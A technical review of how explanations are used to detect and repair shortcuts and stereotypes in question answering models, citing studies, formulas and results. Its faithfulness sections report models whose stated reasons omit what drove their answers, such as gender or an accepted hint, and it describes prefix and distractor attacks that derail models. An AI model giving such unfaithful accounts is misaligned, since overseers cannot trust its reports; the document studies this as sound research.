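# Using explanations to debug and debias question answering models: methods, results and evidence

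## Shortcuts in question answering and the four steps from explanation to better model

Question answering (QA) is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language. A QA model may find the answer in a text, table or image that comes with the question, or in what it stored during training. QA models often score well for reasons that have little to do with the task, because the wording of a question or the look of the answer options gives the answer away. Researchers have tried to detect these shortcuts with explanations, which are any outputs meant to show what a model's answer depended on, and have then changed the data, the training or the model. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the explanation contributed to the repair.

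### Question formats

In the span format, the answer to a question is a stretch of words in a passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions of this kind about Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

In multiple choice, the model picks an answer from a list. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) closely examines a school science question about which of four items would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. The correct answer is the car engine, because burning fuel gives off heat.

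Answering a question about a table often takes several operations. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) pair a table of Summer Olympics with the question of when Greece last hosted them, to which the answer is 2004. A model that ignores the word "Greece" and takes the year from the last row would answer 2012.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image. The first large VQA dataset paired about 204,000 photographs with 614,000 questions, and it is the source of the field's best-known example of a model being right for the wrong reason.

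### One shortcut in detail

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, counted the answers in the VQA dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because the question writers could see the image and seldom asked about objects that weren't in it.

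A model that learns to answer "tennis" whenever a question opens with "What sport is" will be right four times in ten without using the image. It has learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but is not a reason for it. When the shortcut is to answer from the wording of the question alone, VQA researchers call it a language prior.

A shortcut fails when the pattern it relies on no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.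 Both rules fit the training images equally well, so the network had no way to learn from those images which rule its makers wanted.

That experiment contains the two kinds of accuracy that matter from here on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data that resembles the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer holds. For VQA, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, re-sorted the existing questions into a benchmark called VQA-CP, in whose first version "tennis" is the commonest sport in training and "skiing" the commonest in the test. The results for three simple systems of that period, in per cent:

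| System | Original split | Re-sorted split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonest training answer for each question type | 35.13 | 8.39 |
| Model that receives only the question | 48.23 | 20.16 |
| Similar model that also receives the image | 54.40 | 23.51 |

The image added about six points to the third system's score on the original split and about three on the other, so most of its apparent ability to use the image was guessing.

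Text has its own shortcuts. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives a SQuAD question about geological faults that nearly repeats a sentence of its passage, so a model can find the answer by matching words. A model can also combine several shortcuts. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained two language models on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most like the question, or picking the only name of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the three worked. The models scored highest where looking in the first sentence worked, but the other two shortcuts also helped. An explanation that exposes one shortcut may therefore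 leave others in place.

### Testing with part of the input removed

The easiest way to look for shortcuts is a partial-input test, which requires no explanations. Researchers remove the image, the question or the passage and check what the model can still answer. Ho and colleagues cite an early case in which a model given only the questions from one synthetic reading task scored 91%, compared with 93% for the best model given the full input.

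Larger models still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, while describing images they had not been given. The same team trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it, though some of the correct answers without the image must have been lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice.

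A high score on such a test is primarily evidence about the dataset. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark where chance is 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it was prompted to do this task but not trained for it. As Chandak and colleagues point out, a model need not use such a cue when it has the whole question.

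Models may sometimes answer a question they haven't seen by inferring it from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 recent models only the options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team then read the written reasoning of three of the models and found that they often tried to guess the missing question. When they did so on ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge of the subject, so it seems odd to call that a defect in the model.

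A low score without the images also does not prove that the text holds no clues. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a model write new, harder questions for 540 images and then withheld the images from six open models. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%, which is good evidence that these models needed the images. However, nobody trained a model to look for clues in the text, and the prompt can also affect the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they did not mention the omission.

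Partial-input tests thus show where a shortcut is available. People use explanations to find out whether a given model takes a shortcut when it receives the full input, and if so, which one.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the answer. The scores appear as highlighted words in text and as a heat map on an image. For the tennis model, an accurate attribution would give nearly all the weight to "What sport is" and almost none to the picture.

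Written reasons are the model's own account in words, either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

Explanations by internal components are based on single neurons, groups of neurons, or "features" that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the first network's activity. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) applies a feature-based method to SQuAD. Many features are active while a model reads a passage, and the method uses gradients (how much the output would shift if a feature changed slightly) to identify the most influential ones.

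### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect what the model used, from plausible ones, which match what people consider relevant, whether or not the model used it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

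People therefore cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. The usual check on an attribution is erasure, which means deleting the highest-scoring words to see whether the answer changes, or the lowest-scoring words to see whether it stays the same. The weakness of erasure is that it treats the parts of the input as contributing independently. If either of two words is enough for the answer, deleting one changes nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no method will be faithful everywhere, and that it is more sensible to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

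A model's written reasons can differ widely from what drives its answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, by then an old model, which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman, now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

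To measure this, Matton and colleagues compute two quantities for each concept *C*, such as the candidates' gender, in a question *x*. The first is the concept's real effect. They change its value from *c* to *c′*, measure how much the distribution of answers *Y* changes, and average the result over the set 𝒞′ of alternative values.

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}'}D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

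Here *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The second quantity is how often the model's stated reasons cite the concept as an influence on its answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across concepts, so a score near 1 means that the model more often cites the concepts that affect its answers more. On 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them.

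Newer models that reason at length before answering vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When the hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

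### Two meanings of "bias"

"Debiasing" a QA model can mean two things. In one sense, bias is a statistical regularity in a dataset, as in the "tennis" example. Shinoda and colleagues found another in RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, where the word "and" in an option correlates more strongly than any other word with whether the option is right. This kind of bias makes scores misleading but doesn't hurt anyone.

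In the other sense, bias is a social stereotype. One question that Matton and colleagues used describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. The text gives no good ground for naming either. A model that names the poor man is answering from a stereotype. (GPT-3.5 did something stranger: it named whichever man was asking for help, and did so more than twice as often when that man was the rich one.)

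Shortcuts and stereotypes can overlap, since a model may learn a stereotype as a regularity in its training text, but they need different tests. Measuring accuracy on out-of-distribution data exposes a shortcut. The natural test for a stereotype is to swap the people's identities and see whether the answer changes. A repair that passes one test may well fail the other.

### The four steps

For an explanation to have made a QA model better, four things must hold, and each comes with a question:

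1. Finding: is the explanation faithful to the model?
2. Reading: does it reveal a shortcut or stereotype that simpler means had not already shown?
3. Repair: does the change follow from what the explanation revealed?
4. Gain: does the improvement come from that change, and for that reason?

The nurse example fails at the step of finding the problem, because a developer who believed GPT-3.5's stated reasons would have investigated age or skills and ignored gender.

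The tennis example would fail at the reading step. A heat map showing that the model ignored the picture could be perfectly faithful and still add little, because Goyal and colleagues had already found the pattern by counting answers. An explanation can also fail at this step if it is unreadable. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" give a developer nothing specific to work on.

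A repair does not depend on the explanation if people would have tried it anyway. Orgad and colleagues require a useful insight to lead to decisions that nobody would have made without it. Collecting more data or training for longer rarely meets this requirement.

The exothermic reaction question gets through more of the four steps than most examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine without seeing the question, explaining that the other three things belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. The stated reason therefore fitted the model's behaviour on a changed input, which is some evidence that it was faithful, and it suggested a specific repair. But guides to writing exam questions already advise making the options alike, so a careful editor might have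 caught the flaw without the explanation. The repair also improved only one test question and left the model unchanged.

Gains are easy to misread because a repair usually changes more than one thing. Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the language prior by finding, for most questions, a second, similar image with a different answer. On the new test questions, the best model they tested scored 54.22% after training on the old data and 59.14% after training on the new data. The new training set was also about twice as large. When they cut it to the old size, the model scored 56.08%, so about three of the five points came with the extra data and two with the balancing. The gains for the other two models split in much the same way.

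When a repair uses the explanations themselves in training, the corresponding check is a random-explanation control, which repeats the whole procedure with random or deliberately wrong explanations. If the score rises just as much, the improvement did not depend on having the right explanations.

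## Scoring the words of a question to see what a model relies on

The most direct way to score the words of a question is to delete each one in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. This takes a separate run of the model for every word. The gradient (the output's sensitivity to a slight change in the input) scores all the words at once, but it can miss words that matter. Integrated gradients was designed to fix this, and researchers soon used it to look for shortcuts in QA models.

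### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the variable gets no credit even though the output depends only on that variable. The same can happen when a QA model is almost certain of its answer.

Their solution is to measure the gradient along a whole path. The path begins at a baseline, which is an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. It then runs in a straight line to the real input. The score of input *i* is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by how far that input moved:

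$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 F_i\big((1-t)\,x'+t\,x\big)\,dt$$

Here *F* is the model's output, such as the probability it gives to its answer, *F*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of *F* for input *i*, *x* is the real input, *x′* is the baseline and *t* is the fraction of the path covered. In practice, averaging over 20 to 300 points is usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input:

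$$\sum_i IG_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

A toy model has two words, *a* and *b*, each equal to 0 when absent and 1 when present, and its output is *F* = 0.8*a* + 0.1*ab*. The word *b* has an effect only if *a* is also present. On the straight path from (0,0) to (1,1), both words equal *t*. The gradient for *a* is 0.8 + 0.1*b*, which averages 0.85, and the gradient for *b* is 0.1*a*, which averages 0.05. These averages are the words' scores, and their sum, 0.90, equals the rise in the output. Deleting one word at a time would give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0 because both include the 0.1 that requires both words.

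However, the model *F* = 0.85*a* + 0.05*b* would produce the same two scores, even though *b* contributes to its output without *a*. Scores for single words cannot distinguish these models, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs. This matters for questions because the role of "how" depends on the word after it, as in "how many" and "how symmetrical".

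Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to this claim and gives four new sets of requirements. Within a certain class of methods, only integrated gradients meets each set. But a method can meet all of these requirements and still mislead if its baseline represents a missing word poorly.

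In an early use of the method, Sundararajan and colleagues scored question words for a small model trained to predict the type of answer a question calls for. The model sensibly relied on "how many" to predict a number. But for "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", it treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, a mistake a developer could spot without knowing the model.

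### Three question answering models under test

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to three models, which answer questions about images, tables and passages respectively. The image model, a network by Kazemi and Elqursh, chose from 3,000 common answers and got 61.1% of the validation questions right. Its baseline was the same image with the question replaced by padding, the filler that the network uses to lengthen short questions.

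One photograph came with the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores, so researchers changed the others. The model still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were and "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

They then ranked words by how often each was the top-scoring word in a question, and deleted every word from the questions except those at the top of the list. Keeping only "color" preserved more than half of the original accuracy. Most of that didn't depend on the word, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with an empty question, answering about 27% of questions correctly.

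Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from the empty-question result that the model relied largely on the image. The result doesn't clearly show this, because common answers such as "yes" are often right whatever the image shows.

When the team replaced the subject of each correctly answered question with an unrelated low-scoring noun, such as "childhood" or "copyrights", the model gave the same answer 75.6% of the time.

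The strongest experiment used the scores to predict what would make the model fail. The team built three prefixes from generic words that often scored high, and three control prefixes from words that did not. None of the prefixes changes a question's meaning.

| Prefix added to every question | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.1 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
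| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| Right despite all three of these | 19 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |
| Right despite all three controls | 46.9 |

Length cannot explain the whole difference, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words. There were only three handwritten controls, but the result is still decent evidence that the scores identified words that affected the model.

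The table model, Neural Programmer, turned each question into a short program of operations on the table and answered 33.5% of the questions correctly on the dataset by Pasupat and Liang. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the program included the operation "first", which takes the top row. That worked only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. Accuracy fell to 23% on existing tables whose contents and row order other researchers had altered.

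Meaningless phrases did even more damage here. Adding "in not a lot of words" or "if its all the same" before or after the question reduced accuracy to 5.6%, and two further phrases brought it down to 3.3%. Two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", left it at 27.1%. The model also depended on words that people leave out when they type a search. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered one of the operations, and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Deleting such words throughout lowered accuracy to 28.5%.

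Mudrakarta and colleagues studied an existing attack on passages by Jia and Liang, who add a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but doesn't change the correct one. Of 1,000 such attacks on a SQuAD model, 508 succeeded. The attack succeeded in 37% of cases where the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, compared with 60% of the rest. For example, "Australia" scored high in a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia. Adding a false sentence about New Zealand did not change the model's answer, but adding one about Australia did. In that example the team also moved the added sentence to the start of the passage, so the word may not fully explain the change.

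The team did not change any model's parameters. They suggest better training data or a model design that makes it harder to ignore words, and for the table model they suggest training on shuffled tables, but they tested none of these fixes. They mention that a different table model gained 7% from training on altered tables, but that gain did not come from attributions. The study therefore provides evidence about finding and interpreting shortcuts, but not about fixing them or improving the model.

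### What attribution added

Two years earlier, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, had found much the same weakness without using attributions. They gave three image models the beginning of each question and added words from left to right. With half the question, the simplest model gave the same answer as it did with the full question 40% of the time, and it reached 68% of its full-question accuracy. For the winner of that year's VQA competition, the figures were 45% and 67%.

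They also deleted one part of speech at a time. Deleting question words such as "what" and "how" changed most of the answers, while deleting pronouns had the least effect. The simplest model scored 54% with the image and the question, and 24% with the image alone. It therefore kept 44% of its accuracy without the question, almost exactly the share that Mudrakarta and colleagues later reported for a different network.

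The two teams interpreted this kind of result in opposite ways. Agrawal and colleagues compared how often answers changed when they added the question to the image and when they added the image to the question. Adding the question changed many more answers, so they concluded that the question mostly determined the answer. Their comparison is more informative than a single score on empty questions, and its result is consistent with the language prior that Goyal and colleagues found by counting answers.

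Mudrakarta and colleagues reasonably argue that their analysis explains the earlier results and goes further, since a word like "color" often comes in the middle of a question, where cutting off the end would not single it out. Their scores also identified particular words, which helped in building the prefix attacks. But the general finding, that generic question words drive the answers and many other words hardly matter, could already be drawn from deletion.

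Some of the new findings also depend less on attribution than they appear to. Mudrakarta and colleagues gave the table model an empty question, which is a partial-input test, and found that it had a default program for each table. About 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched that default. They then used attribution to link the defaults to column names. On tables with columns such as "gold" and "silver", the model tended to skip the last row, presumably because medal tables often end with a total. That link is helpful because it suggests a specific repair, such as training on medal tables without totals.

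Mudrakarta and colleagues did not check whether a list of the most frequent words would have preserved as much accuracy. That comparison would have helped to show how much the scores contributed, because the top six words on the image model's list were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", all of which are common in questions about images. The researchers also read the scores themselves, so testing whether other people can use attributions would take separate experiments.

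### Deleting the words that score lowest

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied the erasure check to low-scoring words, one word at a time, in a procedure called input reduction. They define the importance of a word as the drop in the probability of the model's original answer *y* when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

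To save time, they estimated each word's importance from the gradient. They removed the least important word, scored the remaining words again, and continued as long as the answer stayed the same. When they searched over several low-scoring words at each step, they found even shorter versions. They shortened only the question, not the passage or image.

The questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA. One passage describes how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to just "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

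Feng and colleagues showed online workers 200 questions from each dataset. When the questions were shortened, the workers' F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct spans, fell from 80.58 to 31.72 on SQuAD, and their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60% on VQA. In another example, the least important word to the model in "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", although the passage described the practice grounds of two teams.

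Removing a single word can also change the scores of the remaining words abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important when one other word was removed. A developer who saw only one of these heat maps would be misled about the word's importance.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. Another possibility is that the passage or image already favours one answer, which the model gives unless the question changes it. Either way, a model's answer to "did" is weak evidence of how it handled the full question, because training had not prepared it for one-word questions. The VQA network, which Mudrakarta and colleagues also studied, still answered "yellow" when "What color is the flower?" was cut to "flower?". So "color", the top word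 on their list, was not necessary for that answer.

Unlike Mudrakarta and colleagues, this team went on to retrain the models. They rewarded correct answers to full questions and, at the same time, uncertainty about the reduced ones:

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}H\big(f(y\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here *x̃* is a reduced question, *λ* sets the weight of the second term, and *H* is entropy, which is highest when a model gives every answer equal probability.

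| Measure | SQuAD before | SQuAD after | VQA before | VQA after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's accuracy on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 | 61.61 | 61.54 |
| Average words left after reduction | 2.27 | 4.97 | 2.30 | 2.87 |
| People's score on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person could probably answer. Feng and colleagues also ran, in effect, a random-explanation control by retraining the models on questions shortened at random to the same lengths. This did not raise accuracy or make the reduced questions longer, so the choice of which words to remove mattered.

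The retraining made the explanations more sensible, but it mainly improved how the models behaved under input reduction, which is what the team had trained them on. Accuracy on full questions barely changed, and the team did not test the models on data where a shortcut fails.

### Word scores on current models

All of these networks are obsolete, and current models seem to need more of the question. To test whether shorter prompts save money, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted whole grammatical classes of words from questions before giving them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deleting function words such as "the" and "in" already lowered accuracy, and deeper cuts lowered it to as little as single digits. The deeper cuts also came with shorter allowed replies, which may explain some of the drop. Unlike input reduction, this method did not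 search for the words each model could do without.

Researchers disagree about whether integrated gradients still works. *GrAInS* (2025) reports that it gave the most reliable attributions of the gradient methods compared, for both language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it performs poorly on large language models. Near the baseline, the interpolated word embeddings on the path are unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often score highest.

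If something similar happened in 2018, some of the high scores for words like "how" and "there" may have come from the method rather than the model. The prefix experiment is better evidence than the scores because it measured the model's behaviour directly.

Choosing a baseline is part of the difficulty. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses padding for the text and a black image for the picture, much as the early studies did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that language models that generate one word at a time never learn to treat padding or zeros as missing information. Its model is trained to fill in masked words, so a mask is a natural baseline for it. *ABLE* (2026) skips the path from baseline to input and uses the gradient at the real input, partly for speed, but this brings back the problem of flat regions.

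Even a good attribution may not explain a mistake. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines why models ranked a wrong token (a word or piece of a word) above the right one on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of math problems, neither word scores nor a map of the model's internal connections explained a substantial share of the failures.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods rank parts of the image too low when they score image and text together. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two of these methods put no part of the image among the ten most important inputs, but did include answer letters and punctuation. A developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was relying on a language prior instead of the image. The paper's own method also counts indirect influence through the model's written reasoning, and adjusts the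 balance between image and text by masking each of them. Deleting inputs in order of this method's scores made the model's original response unlikely faster than using the scores from seven other methods.

### From scores to training

Several teams have used attributions to change current models. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds up integrated gradients over stretches of written reasoning to choose what a model should learn from. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to neurons. Yuan and colleagues used their attribution scores to decide which tokens deserve credit during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, averaged 60.19 on eight benchmarks before training, 63.99 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.27 after reinforcement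 learning with the attributions. This comparison does not show whether random scores would have helped as much.

The most relevant experiment aims directly at the language prior. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, score each word and image region by how far it pulls a model towards the answer it would give without the image. They use Shapley values, which average what a part adds over every order in which the parts could arrive. In the toy model above, *a* adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.85, the same as its integrated gradient. The quantity they divide up for a set of parts *S* is

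$$v(S)=D_{KL}(p_{LM}\,\|\,p_{\emptyset})-D_{KL}(p_{LM}\,\|\,p_S)$$

where *p*<sub>LM</sub> is the distribution of answers from the text alone, *p*<sub>∅</sub> the distribution with all the parts hidden, and *p*<sub>S</sub> the distribution with only the parts in *S* visible. They combine the scores into one number for each question, which is high when the words pull towards the text-only answer and the image fails to pull away.

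Nine models were tested on pictures that contradict common sense, with statements such as "Drones were not used in the Revolutionary War", which is false in the picture. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. This gap is less impressive than it looks because the score measures closeness to the text-only answer, which is usually wrong on this benchmark, so high scores should predict errors. On ordinary yes/no questions about photographs, a wrong answer from Qwen3-VL-8B had a higher score than a right one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

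Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues then fine-tuned eight models on 6,000 ordinary yes/no questions, with a penalty for a high score. Accuracy on the contradictory pictures was 4.5 points higher on average than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. The results varied between training runs, and for one model the gain of 2.2 points was smaller than the standard deviation of 3.8. Still, this is a real improvement on a current problem, and the same training without the penalty is a sensible control.

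To limit the computation needed for training, the team did not score individual words. They treated the whole question as one part and the whole image as another, and ran the model with both, with each alone and with neither. The penalty is therefore closer to a partial-input test than to a heat map. All the reported gains are on images where moving away from the text-only answer is usually correct, so they don't show whether the models got better or worse at ordinary questions.

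The finer scores did guide a search for prefixes that would make Qwen3-VL-8B rely more on the image. For each of 374 questions it had answered wrongly, another model proposed dozens of prefixes, and the search kept the one with the lowest score. The chosen prefixes corrected 113 answers, compared with 7 when every question had the prefix "Please answer the following:". The best prefixes were generic instructions to look at the image, which a developer might have tried anyway. The questions were also all true/false, so any prefix that changed a wrong answer corrected it.

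## Whether a reader can find an unknown shortcut from an explanation

When Mudrakarta and colleagues interpreted their own word scores, earlier experiments had already suggested what to look for. A developer who takes over an unfamiliar model has no such guidance. To measure how much an explanation would help, researchers plant a shortcut by training a model to rely on a cue they have chosen. They confirm that the model relies on the cue, then check whether the explanation points to it. One of the two main studies of this kind used text classifiers and the other used image classifiers, so their findings apply to question answering models only by analogy.

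### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used film reviews, which a model labels as positive or negative, and Wikipedia comments, which it labels as toxic or not. They copied some of the examples, which enlarged the dataset by 20%. They inserted a made-up word, such as "#0" or "#1", at a random place in each copy. These words appeared nowhere in the original data. They then set each copy's label to match the inserted word, regardless of the rest of the text.

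They then trained two models of the same design, one on the enlarged data and one on the original data. On test examples that all contained a planted word, the model trained with planted words scored almost 100%, and the other scored 50%, which is chance. A model that scores this well must be using the planted words, so a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. In harder versions, the label depended on two planted words appearing together, or on their order.

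The team measured each attribution method by its precision, which is the share of planted words it ranks at the top:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|top_k(x)\cap gt_k(x)|}{k}$$

Here *D* is the test set, *k* is the number of planted words in the shortcut, *top*<sub>k</sub> is the set of *k* highest-scoring words, and *gt*<sub>k</sub> is the set of planted words. The table gives the precision for a single planted word in BERT, a widely used language model of the time, and in an LSTM, an older kind of network. LIME, in the last row, repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results.

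| Attribution method | BERT, short reviews | BERT, comments | LSTM, short reviews | LSTM, comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Gradient, average value | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of masks or unknown words | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
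| LIME | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top two rows use the same gradient but score it differently. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. For BERT, scoring by the list's magnitude found the planted word almost every time, while scoring by its average found it less than half the time. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros missed the planted word in most of the short reviews.

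An explanation method that worked on an easy shortcut did not always work on a harder one. On long film reviews, gradient times input had perfect precision for the LSTM when the shortcut was a single word, but only 0.35 when the label depended on two words together.

On real text, the methods can give contradictory results. In one review, the word "eastwood" had the highest score under one method, the lowest under two others and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model was judging films by their actors could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

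With the right attribution method, the planted word stood out in BERT even though the method had no information about the shortcut, and a reader who saw "#0" highlighted in review after review would surely become suspicious. But it is hard to know which method to use, since the gradient score that worked best for BERT worked poorly for an LSTM applied to comments. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting a shortcut of the type one is worried about and choosing the method that finds it. This requires guessing the type, and it works only for shortcuts that highlighted words can show. Matching words between a question and its passage, a common shortcut in reading comprehension, is hard to recognise from highlights alone.

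### Planted tags, stripes and blur

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) separates cases where the developer already suspects a particular cue from cases where the developer has no idea what the cue might be. Earlier success stories had mixed these cases together.

Their models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognised dog breeds. The team added a cue to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model *f* had come to rely on the cue, they added it to images that the model did not already assign to that class *j*, and counted how often the answer switched:

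$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x+\text{cue})=j\,\big|\,f(x)\neq j\big)$$

They counted a model as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps, using a measure of visual similarity on which random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the bone-age model that relied on the tag, integrated gradients maps of tagged images scored 0.67 against an ideal map highlighting only the tag. When the cue was blur instead of a tag, the score was 0.19. A reader could therefore use the maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but not about blur.

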